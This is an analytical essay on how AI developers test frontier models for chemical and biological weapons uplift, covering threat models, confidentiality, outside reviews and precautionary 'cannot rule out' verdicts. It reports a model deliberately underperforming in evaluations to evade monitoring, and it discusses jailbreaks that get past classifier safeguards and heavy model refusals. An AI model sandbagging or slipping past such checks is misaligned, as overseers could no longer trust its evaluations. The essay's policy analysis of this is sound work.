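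Refusals are the easiest way to see the problem. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions on a SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens. If SecureBio counted each refusal as a wrong answer, Opus 4 could not have scored above 10 per cent, whatever it knew. On the questions it answered, it did better than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7 per cent, although those questions may have been easier. For this reason, evaluators often use versions of a model without trained refusals, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed even without safeguards.

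Other causes are harder to spot. NTI observes that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and evaluators do not always report the setting. A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Because the model was acting under instruction, this is not evidence that Astra hid any biological ability.

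When developers rule out a danger, they could make that conclusion easier to trust by showing how the model's score changes with more computing time. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks Anthropic to do this for an RNA sequence design task. If the score levels off, more computing time probably would not help. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluators stopped too soon to rule anything out.

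Elicitation is not enough if the test itself would miss the ability. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic warned that the automatic grading may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not work, and it plans to retire the test. According to NTI, a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to it and the evaluators elicited the model adequately.

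### Closeness to harm against openness

A test that only loosely resembles an attack could be replaced with one that resembles it more closely, and SecureBio agrees that a valid test should measure a specific threat as directly as possible. But the questions and answers in the closer test would also be more useful to an attacker, so its makers might have to keep all of them private and go without outside scrutiny.

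SecureBio could describe its Virology Capabilities Test publicly in some detail partly because the test leaves out the most hazardous material. ABLE, which tests whether a model can use specialised biological AI tools for work with dangerous applications, is closer to a real threat, and SecureBio reserves it for independent assessments instead of licensing it openly. Publishing a test would also damage it, because questions that circulate online can end up in a model's training data.

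Outsiders can therefore most easily check the tests that bear least directly on harm. SecureBio suggests giving auditors private access and publishing detailed accounts of the method, but concedes that this helps only "a little bit". NTI's group won't solve this problem, because its members may discuss only public information.

This trade-off applies mainly to the contents of a test. Without publishing any test questions, a developer can usually disclose the type of attacker, the general route and the score that would rule out danger, as the sample wording in the STREAM standard shows. This does not establish whether fuller threat models must stay secret.

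### What a high score can still support

If a model scores high, the developer can't use the test to rule out danger, so it has to point to another obstacle, such as the need for hands-on skills or materials, or to its safeguards.

Scores can also show how fast models are improving. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years and models from nine companies, all tested under identical settings. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes an index that combines several of these tests into one number, which has clearly risen over successive generations. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse more, so a lower score need not mean less ability. The index doesn't mark the point at which models become dangerous, and SecureBio doubts that biology has a single clear threshold.

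Such comparisons require tests that still distinguish between models, so the difficult tasks that Ellison and colleagues identified are useful. When a test saturates, evaluators can run its successor on some of the same models to keep the record continuous.

Small differences in score deserve little weight. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 59 per cent to 56 on Anthropic's version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but trailed it by 55 to 59 after Anthropic updated the test. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53 per cent on World-Class Bio in April 2026, but its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol implies a score of about 59 for GPT-5.5. That gap of about six points is not much smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol's nine-point improvement on its predecessor.

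SecureBio's most ambitious proposal is to find "correlates of uplift", test results that predict the results of laboratory trials. If one model helped volunteers avoid a common mistake in a laboratory technique and another didn't, a test on that technique should show the same difference. Evaluators could then use the test to estimate the uplift from later models without running a new trial each time. To find such tests, they would need detailed records of how volunteers used the models in trials large enough to trust, and SecureBio considers only one trial so far to be large enough.

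## The developers' defence: detailed threat models exist but are confidential

Developers can respond to the demand for a list of paths to harm by saying that they already have one, far more detailed than what a system card shows, and that publishing it would help people who want to cause harm. If so, labels such as "CBRN uplift" are deliberately vague, and developers publish the risk category and their conclusion but withhold the reasoning.

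### How a published threat model could help an attacker

A good threat model identifies the steps at which most attackers fail and the steps at which an AI model would help them most. Anyone planning an attack would like to know both. Much of the science is already public, but a beginner doesn't know which parts matter, and the specialists who ranked the possible paths have already worked that out. Their reasons for setting a path aside could be just as useful. An attacker who learns that nearly everyone fails at one step can choose another path and avoid a year of failed attempts.

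A detailed threat model would also show where a company's protections are weak. Anthropic guards its stronger models with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read a conversation and block dangerous answers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company trains these classifiers on the uses identified in its threat models, and its protection is weaker against approaches to CBRN weapons that it has not focused on. An attacker with a list of the approaches it has focused on would know which ones to avoid.

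McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote the STREAM reporting standard and want developers to disclose much more, accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. Their examples are detailed information on acquiring weapons, on completing critical parts of an attack, and on particular pathogens where that information is not widely known. They also mention "attention hazards". A company that announces that its model can help with a weapon may prompt people to try it, some of them only out of curiosity. Publishing a detail is also irreversible, whereas a company that withholds one can release it later.

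These are good reasons to hide the exact steps and the point at which the model helps, but much weaker reasons to hide the attacker, the baseline or the scale of the harm.

### What developers publish and what they withhold

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google says it drew its CBRN scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own experts, but it does not list the scenarios. It estimated the harm each one could cause and used these estimates, which it admits are highly uncertain, to prioritise them.

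The tests seem to have been quite specific. Google's experts divided each scenario into stages and, for each stage, wrote a short summary of what somebody could find with the internet alone. They then tried to get something better from the model on behalf of a specified attacker. Google therefore had the attacker, path and comparison that critics ask for, but readers cannot see the stages or the summaries. Google's finding of "minimal uplift" depends on how good those summaries were. A poor summary would make the model look more helpful than it is, while one more thorough than a beginner could produce alone would understate how much the model helps beginners. Readers also cannot tell what changed when "subsequent analysis" led Google to clear an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, after at first being unable to do so.

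The same report discloses much more about cyberattacks. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the last 15 years, divided them into seven named phases, and asked one or two specialists on each case what each phase had cost the attackers. It could name the phases safely because they are general. Biology has similarly general outlines, such as the six stages that Anterola and colleagues use, or the chain from intention to release in the review by Peppin and colleagues. Without naming a pathogen, Google could have reported at which of those stages Gemini 3 Pro was weak.

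McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and "our reasoning for the deployment decision". The promise does not mention threat models, though OpenAI should have at least an outline of one, since its policy requires a causal path to severe harm for every danger it tracks. But its public threshold includes no steps between the novice and the known threat.

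Anthropic discloses the most. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) has separate chapters on known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The table compares the report's account of known weapons with Google's account of CBRN.

| Part of the threat model | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and resources | individuals or small groups with modest resources and, for example, an undergraduate science degree | "low to medium resourced actors" |
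| Steps | a process that takes months, otherwise unnamed | scenarios in stages, unnamed |
| Where the model helps | sustained advice, over dozens of questions and weeks or months | "key stages", unnamed |
| Comparison | the public internet | the public internet |
| Harm | catastrophe, with priority for pandemics | harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic also explains its priorities. It puts pandemics first because one would do so much harm that even rare attempts matter. It considers chemical weapons less likely to cause a catastrophe of that size, since attackers would probably need many smaller attacks and the authorities could notice the early ones. It left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the report because getting materials is a bigger obstacle for attackers than getting knowledge, although it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

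The most useful thing it discloses is Anthropic's assumption that a non-expert would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about "universal jailbreaks", which are tricks that get past a model's protections on almost any question in a field while leaving the answers good. It concedes that somebody might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone, and it has less confidence in its safeguards against this. The 2025 safeguards report "provisionally excluded" threats of this kind from its main analysis. Readers can follow and dispute this reasoning without knowing anything about pathogens, and an attacker learns almost nothing from it about making a weapon.

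Most of the blacked-out passages in the February report concern safeguards. Anthropic removed a whole section on them, along with an appendix and one of eight ways an attacker might get sustained help. It cites public safety for many of its redactions but gives no reason for others. The pages that set out the threat model for known weapons contain no marked redactions. If Anthropic has a fuller version, it is in another document, and readers can't learn from marked redactions what a company left out of a report from the start.

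Anyone who accepts the confidentiality defence therefore has to take the company's word that a detailed threat model exists, that the tests follow from it, and that the threat model is sound. Secrecy makes some of these claims much harder to check than others.

### Whether a detailed threat model exists

The 2025 safeguards report says its summary of the threat models is "not a full characterization, explanation and/or defense" of them, which implies that Anthropic had a fuller version. The report gives three reasons for its redactions: the information could help attackers, some of the content is proprietary, and the internal version contains "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". The third reason means that part of what Anthropic withheld was unfinished. Readers can't tell which reason applies to a given redaction.

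Anthropic has since tightened its rules. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, it discloses every redaction in a public Risk Report and aims to justify each one briefly. Acceptable reasons include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The legal duties include export controls and national security restrictions, so the company may have no choice about redacting details on nuclear weapons.

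Anthropic could not use this defence for novel weapons in February 2026, when it wrote that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" showing what sort of AI help was most likely to matter. It still reported seven kinds of evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the risk to be low but very uncertain. On a test of creative biology, the model scored 0.60 against 0.14 for people with PhDs, which Anthropic called a weak signal with no clear link to a threshold. The model also passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks, but without a threat model nobody could say whether that was a lot. Outsiders who assumed that a confidential analysis connected these scores to a danger would have been wrong, and they could know this only because Anthropic disclosed that it had no detailed threat models.

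The July policy redefines the threshold for novel weapons and says that, at that threshold, Anthropic will identify "the most concerning specific threat pathways" and share recommendations about them with policymakers. Listing this as a future step suggests that the work was still incomplete.

Whether the threat model exists is nevertheless the easiest of the three points to settle. Without revealing anything sensitive, an outsider who has read it could confirm in two sentences that it exists, when the company last revised it, and whether it covers the attacker, the steps and the comparison.

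### Whether the tests follow from it

Many of the facts that readers need could be published safely. For example, Ho and Berg found that Anthropic had not given the range of possible scores in its planning trial. Google reports that outside testers, whom it does not name, found that Gemini 3 Pro had "moderate" potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear matters, on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. Google doesn't explain what "moderate" means, and it is hard to see how an explanation would help an attacker.

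The STREAM standard is a good guide to how much a developer can safely report. McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 criteria in six groups and award a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

| Group | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | attacker, route of misuse, the scores that would count as evidence, a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | number of questions, how graders marked the answers, how often they agreed |
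| Elicitation | exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, how evaluators drew out its ability |
| Model's performance | typical and best scores, margin of error, number of runs |
| Baseline | who the human participants were, how well they did, how their test differed from the model's |
| Interpretation | what would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to study the results, any notable disagreements |

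Only the first group has much to do with weapons. A company could fill in most of the other five without mentioning a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues also changed or dropped criteria that their expert advisers thought were too sensitive.

When a detail is dangerous, the developer can leave it out of the public report and give it to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. The developer loses no marks if the report confirms this and includes a statement from that party. The standard also shows how to publish a sample question from a sensitive test. Its example blacks out the pathogen and the method, but still shows how long the removed passages are, how much detail a good answer needs, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

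If the outside party confirms only that it received a file, readers learn only that the file exists. To show that the tests follow from the threat model, it would have to confirm that the tested skill corresponds to a step at which the attacker would otherwise fail, and that the cut-off score fits the amount of help the attacker needs. It can confirm both without naming the step.

STREAM has two limits that bear on this defence. It covers only how tests are reported, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test. Its first version is also meant for benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. Google based its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro mainly on tests other than benchmarks.

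### Whether it is sound

A confidential threat model may be wrong even if the tests fit it. The experts may have overestimated a barrier or missed an easier path. Secrecy is most harmful here, because people cannot judge a list of steps they have not read. The public can check general assumptions, such as Anthropic's view that attackers need months of help, but not whether the list is complete.

Sharing a confidential report widely within a company may not be enough to catch its gaps. Anthropic shares its final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, yet in the February report it overlooked one way of reaching its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the correction that Anthropic published in August. For eleven months, the classifiers against biological misuse had not run on the platforms where outside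 contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that vetted them could not have screened out even less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it admitted that it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and it changed its February risk rating from very low to low.

This mistake was about how an attacker would get to the model, not how anyone would make a weapon, but missing a path is the mistake that matters most in a threat model. The February report's list of eight ways to get sustained help had looked thorough. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a related point about the company's eight paths to harm from misaligned AI. A company's success against eight dangers it prepared for is little evidence of how it would handle one it didn't think of.

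Some critics accept that the details must stay secret and ask for auditors instead. They want each developer to hire specialists with no stake in the result, let them examine the tests and the reasoning in full, and have them state publicly what they concluded and how sure they are. They also want the developer to quantify its own uncertainty where it can. A developer could avoid the audit by publishing far more about the tests its verdict depends on, but developers are reluctant because of information hazards.

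Auditors would also help with the attention hazard, the risk that announcing a dangerous ability encourages attacks. This risk gives a company a legitimate reason to keep quiet, but the company also has a commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell which one led to its silence. An auditor with no commercial interest in the outcome could decide whether to announce the ability instead.

Reviewers who are both expert and independent are hard to find. Anthropic consulted Deloitte and SecureBio on its threat models, and both also helped build its tests. They probably know the subject as well as anyone outside government, but they would be reviewing their own work.

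### Who may see the full version

As written, Anthropic's policy comes close to what these critics want. Anthropic requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and rules out teams whose success depends entirely on work for AI companies. It lets reviewers see everything in a Risk Report except what it must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It says it would not withhold a passage from them merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak. The reviewers then publish their opinion of the evidence and reasoning. They also say whether the redactions were justified and whether any missing material matters to their disagreements with the company.

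This supports much of the critics' case. If a few outsiders can safely read the full text of a threat model, information hazards are a reason to keep it from the public but don't explain why nobody independent has checked it.

The policy makes such a review compulsory only when two conditions hold. The report must be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who reads only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The model must also be "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by AI research alone. A model meets this condition if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. GovAI calls this second condition "a very high bar". Because biological capabilities don't count towards it, Anthropic could redact its entire biological threat model for an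 AI model that surpasses every virologist without triggering a compulsory review.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, request a review at any time and approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report when Anthropic published it, and thezvi thinks it should at least request one for the next report.

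Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and told it to look for omissions and excessive redactions in the August draft. The Next Web reports that the review, which took 24 minutes, criticised the company for removing all mention of one incident when it could have published an abstract description. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. The episode suggests that the company sometimes removes more than it needs to, although a Claude model is not an independent judge of Anthropic and the incident concerned AI behaviour rather than weapons.

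The law gives regulators some access too. California's SB 53 allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU Code of Practice goes further, because companies that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but can publish only summaries.

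Neither arrangement gives the public an official opinion on whether a company's threat models are sound, even though the regulator may know more about them than the public does. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger rules, under which developers would publish their findings and answer to a government agency with the power to act on those findings.

### What one outside review found

An outside review of another part of the February report shows what reviewers can do with access to confidential material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR did not review the two chapters on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks the expertise to compare AI research with work on CBRN weapons.

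Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic had asked them to clarify. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The public statement was therefore inaccurate, and ordinary readers could not have discovered the error. METR expected Anthropic to correct it, and found the company's other summaries generally consistent with the private material.

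METR's more serious objection was to the questionnaire, which it had also seen in private. On the key question, the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent. Employees who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as those who put it at 49 per cent, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR also found that Anthropic's threat model considered whether AI could automate research completely, but not whether it might speed research up dangerously while people still chose its direction.

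In the end METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied heavily on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible sign of such automation. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

A reviewer of a biological threat model would have less outside evidence to check it against than a reviewer of a threat model about automated science. If an AI model were automating whole fields of science, people would notice within months. Biological attacks are so rare that several months without one would be expected whether or not the model had made them easier. The review would therefore depend much more on the confidential reasoning.

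Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review, though it didn't use it and removed nothing from the text. How much a veto matters depends on how many reviewers a company can try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a threat model an even chance of being sound, and that a reviewer approves 80 per cent of sound ones and 20 per cent of unsound ones. After one favourable review, the chance that the threat model is sound is 80 per cent. Now suppose that the company can quietly consult three such reviewers and publish only a favourable opinion. An unsound threat model would get at least one approval about 49 per cent of the time, and a sound one about 99 per cent of the time:

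chance that it is sound = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.49) ≈ 67%.

Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly at every stage that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if it had never been published. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive passages but not block a review.

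## What a "cannot rule out" verdict shows

Someone at the company has to turn the threat model and test results into a verdict. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with stronger safeguards after failing to establish that it was below the company's lower biological or CBRN threshold. None of them had established that its model was dangerous, but readers can easily mistake such a precautionary designation for a finding that the model is dangerous.

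### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made the first of these designations in May 2025. It wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections, but its policy required them anyway because the burden of proof lay with the company. When Anthropic cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had warned that later models might need more protection. It also wanted to practise running the new safeguards before they became necessary. It reserved the right to loosen them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

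The test results were mixed. According to the system card, Anthropic's outside specialists from Deloitte saw substantially more risk in some steps toward a biological weapon, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers. In a test of getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks, Opus 4 never produced a design that both worked and escaped them. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the bioweapons knowledge questions but much better on the two long virology tasks, and the result of the planning trial was close to Anthropic's limit.

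Anthropic also had doubts that none of these scores could resolve. It did not know how much hands-on skill mattered compared with theoretical knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed considered tacit knowledge important, but some thought others overrated it as a barrier. Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in a test carries over to the real world, and its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

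The "CBRN" label was broader than both the evidence and the safeguards. Anthropic relied on the British and American government institutes for chemical tests and ran none itself. The US nuclear security agency tested the models' nuclear and radiological knowledge but gave Anthropic only high-level results. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, quotes Anthropic as saying that the new measures against misuse initially covered only biological weapons, which the company believed accounted for most of the risk. A reader told that Anthropic could not rule out a "CBRN" threshold would probably have assumed that the doubts and the protections extended to all four kinds of weapon.

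### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user. In the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI puts the product in its High category for biology and chemistry, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI also acknowledges there that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the product could do this. It therefore treated the product as High without having found that it met the definition, and the label alone doesn't show that difference.

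OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that, although each new model was only slightly better than the last, the small gains add up. This is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with its predecessor may never see a step big enough to act on. But this reasoning doesn't show where to draw the line, and the scores had no obvious cutoff.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
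|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | no higher than earlier models | every model shown, even GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | the highest of the models shown | still below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | between 63% and 80% | 63% is the 80th-percentile PhD, 80% the experts' consensus |
| Ten World-Class Bio questions | 4 right | o3 averaged 1.5 |

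The last row shows the clearest improvement, but SecureBio had picked questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI reported in April that o3 with web access scored 43 per cent, one point above the median expert. OpenAI later did more to exclude answers that the model could find online, and o3's score fell below the median expert's.

Stein-Perlman's post *ChatGPT Agent* concluded that the new model performed much like o3, but OpenAI treated only the new model as High.

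OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each using a version of the model that did not refuse. They saw the most benefit for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's wrong details could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. This is stronger evidence about trained people than about the novices in OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI also identified help to experts as a second path to harm and built safeguards against it.

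OpenAI lacked definitive evidence despite its detailed work on the threat model. With outside experts, it had divided the path to a weapon into phases and listed dozens of techniques. It marked a step as "critical" if attackers could not skip it, several kinds of attacker shared it, and AI would be central to it. OpenAI used this work mainly to design safeguards.

OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted in Fortune (2025), was not certain the model would enable a novice but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without such protections. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as an example for other developers. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card used almost the same words to apply the designation to the company's next main model.

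### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Google's change of verdict

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) separates two questions that the other companies had merged. The model had reached the alert threshold, an early warning that calls for a closer look, but Google had not yet determined whether it had reached the capability threshold, CBRN uplift level 1. The card's summary table reads "More evaluation needed". Google added safeguards in the meantime and withheld its threat models to prevent misuse.

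The verdict depended mainly on people's judgement. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios from the position of an attacker with few resources. Google then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time it would save. They estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process, but their agreement on this doesn't settle much because they disagreed about the chance of success without the model.

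Google announced in its November report on Gemini 3 Pro that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think did not meet the threshold. Google had already rewritten the threshold in the September version of its framework.

| | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | low-resourced | low to medium resourced |
| Help from the model | significant assistance with scientific protocols | uplift "in reference scenarios" |
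| Result | "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Comparison | no generative AI | no generative AI |

The most important change is in the third row. The old wording concerned what an attacker could do. The new wording concerns expected harm, which also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model triples a lone attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, that somebody tries once every ten years, and that a success kills 10,000 people:

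added expected deaths per year = 0.1 × 0.0002 × 10,000 = 0.2

A company could reasonably decide that this model substantially increases the attacker's ability but adds too little expected harm to count. Google DeepMind's other changes lower the threshold by bringing better-resourced attackers into scope and dropping the word "significantly". The text alone doesn't show whether the threshold went up or down overall.

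Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold under its new framework, while Deep Think had reached that threshold under the old framework. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one public test, LAB-Bench, most clearly on the cloning questions, and showed no significant change on another, the Virology Capabilities Test.

There may be a good reason for this. Google describes the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm, and it had new evidence, including early results from a laboratory trial that used an older Gemini model. But Google had changed the model, the threshold and part of the testing between the two verdicts. Readers could separate these causes if Google published verdicts on both models under both wordings of the threshold. Google kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though the model was below the alert threshold.

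According to the November report, Google includes a safety margin for the limits of its threat models and tests. It gives a model the status "cannot rule out being at the CCL" if the evidence leaves open the possibility that the model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), Google's name for a capability threshold. The status therefore reflects Google's uncertainty as well as the model's capabilities.

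### The next threshold and the newest models

The same difficulty then appeared at the higher thresholds. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic warned that confident rule-outs were getting harder. In February 2026, it wrote in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a clear rule-out of its next CBRN threshold, CBRN-4, "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". CBRN-4 concerned help for much more capable actors, such as state programmes with moderate resources.

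Anthropic nonetheless concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the CBRN-4 threshold. In a trial with experts, the model was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made errors that left protocols unworkable. But Anthropic said the rule-out was less clear than it would like and admitted a "substantial degree of uncertainty". It had a limited understanding of what the threat model should contain. It also knew too little about the attackers and about how a model's abilities would translate into risk, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

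Anthropic was uncertain about both models, but it treated Opus 4 as past the threshold and Opus 4.6 as below the next one. The evidence was different, so the two decisions are not necessarily inconsistent, but they suggest that "cannot rule out" and "does not cross" can rest on similar amounts of doubt. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next major model.

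Zhang connects Anthropic's admission with testimony that David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, gave to Canada's House of Commons in the same month. Krueger said existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic was more pessimistic about what tests can show in biology when it announced the third version of its policy, also in February. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that it was high either.

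OpenAI has since reached a firm verdict in cybersecurity. In 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, its highest level, in a forthcoming model. When it released that model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) described it as the company's first to reach that level. For the higher biological thresholds, companies still report that they can rule the capability out. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare specialists.

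### Why precaution can pay

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the basic argument for these designations to Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company wanted to "bias towards caution" because it could not rule out that Opus 4 was risky, though it did not claim to know that it was. Kaplan pointed out that most other dangerous things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, while COVID had killed millions.

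A simple calculation shows how this can be rational even when the danger is unlikely. Let the safeguards cost 1 unit, in whatever currency, and let a missed danger cost 100. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, and the safeguards would prevent all the harm, then

expected cost without safeguards = p × 100

expected cost with safeguards = 1

The safeguards are worth having if p is above 1 per cent. If they would prevent only half the harm, the break-even point is 2 per cent. If they would prevent all of it and a missed danger costs 1,000 times as much as the safeguards, the break-even point is 0.1 per cent.

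So a designation by a company that reasons this way shows only that its estimate of the chance of danger is above its break-even point. A company that sees a 2 per cent chance and one that sees a 90 per cent chance would announce the same verdict. Readers usually don't know the company's cost ratio, so they can't work out its break-even point.

The calculation also shows how a verdict can change when the estimated risk barely does. If OpenAI had put the chance at 0.9 per cent for o3 and 1.1 per cent for ChatGPT agent, it would have been right to designate only ChatGPT agent. Google's reversal on Deep Think could likewise reflect a small or large revision. No company has reported using such a formula to make its decision. But Anthropic has a probabilistic model of the risk, and publishing even a rough range from it would be more informative than the designation.

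This is also why Ho and Berg could support Anthropic's precaution without contradicting themselves, even though they found no strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The danger was still plausible after the tests, and a plausible catastrophe is enough to justify protection that is not too burdensome.

Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderately to computing costs, and it reported in February 2026 that it had been able to run the ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs". However, the classifiers sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, a drawback that these costs do not reflect.

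At higher thresholds the ratio could be much worse. Anthropic warned that some of the safeguards it had once planned might be impossible for one company to provide alone. It cited a RAND finding that the strongest level of security against theft, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". If safeguards cost half as much as the harm they would prevent, a company that weighs only costs will designate a model only when it thinks the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. The same uncertain evidence could therefore lead to a "cannot rule out" verdict at one threshold and a "does not cross" verdict at the next.

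### Four explanations for the inconclusive results

Critics of broad risk labels tend to see "cannot rule out" verdicts as confirmation that the companies never specified what they were testing for. There are at least three other explanations, and each leads us to expect something different.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The threat model is too vague | companies with detailed threat models reach clear verdicts; new wording can change a verdict without new evidence |
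| The tests are saturated | doubt begins when scores pass the old cut-offs, and harder tests remove it |
| Nobody knows how much the physical work holds attackers back | doubt survives better wording and harder written tests; verdicts are clearer where evaluators can test the harmful act itself |
| Doubt is convenient | companies designate models when safeguards are ready and cheap, and find rule-outs when safeguards would be expensive |

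**A vague threat model** is a better explanation for Opus 4.6 than for the other cases, because Anthropic cited its limited understanding of the threat model and the attackers as a reason for its uncertainty. It partly explains Google's verdicts, since Google's level of concern fell after it redefined the threshold, but Google also had new evidence. ChatGPT agent is the hardest case for the critics, because OpenAI had a detailed account of the steps and still could not reach a clear verdict about novices. Critics can fairly reply that OpenAI never defined how much help is "meaningful", but that is a much narrower complaint than a vague threat model. A number for "meaningful" would also have been of little use unless OpenAI could measure how much help novices actually got.

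**Saturated tests** explain the timing better than anything else. Anthropic could clear Sonnet 3.7 but not Opus 4, and between the two, scores on several tests had come close to its cut-offs or passed them. Anthropic's description of the "zone of ambiguity" is almost a definition of saturation. But some tests were not saturated. Opus 4 was well below human level at interpreting figures and never fully passed the DNA-ordering test, and ChatGPT agent was still behind the median expert on ProtocolQA. The companies didn't consider these low scores enough to rule out the danger.

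Uncertainty about the physical work explains why better tests and wording have not removed the doubt. Anthropic did not know how much hands-on skill mattered, OpenAI's experts thought that inexperienced users would still need it, and Google warned that making such weapons is "prone to failure" and requires restricted tools and materials. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended.

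The uncertainty about physical work was just as great for Sonnet 3.7 and o3, so it can't by itself explain the change in mid-2025. It probably mattered little while scores were low and became important when they rose, because companies then needed to know how much the laboratory work would still hold people back, and nobody could tell them.

The verdict on Astra supports this explanation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Evaluators can observe much of this directly, because an attack on a test network either works or fails and doesn't depend on anyone's manual skill, whereas biological evaluators have only proxy tests. OpenAI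 went from doubt to a definite finding. However, its cyber threshold is also more specific than its biological one, so critics of broad labels can cite the case too. The case can't separate the effect of clear wording from the effect of direct testing.

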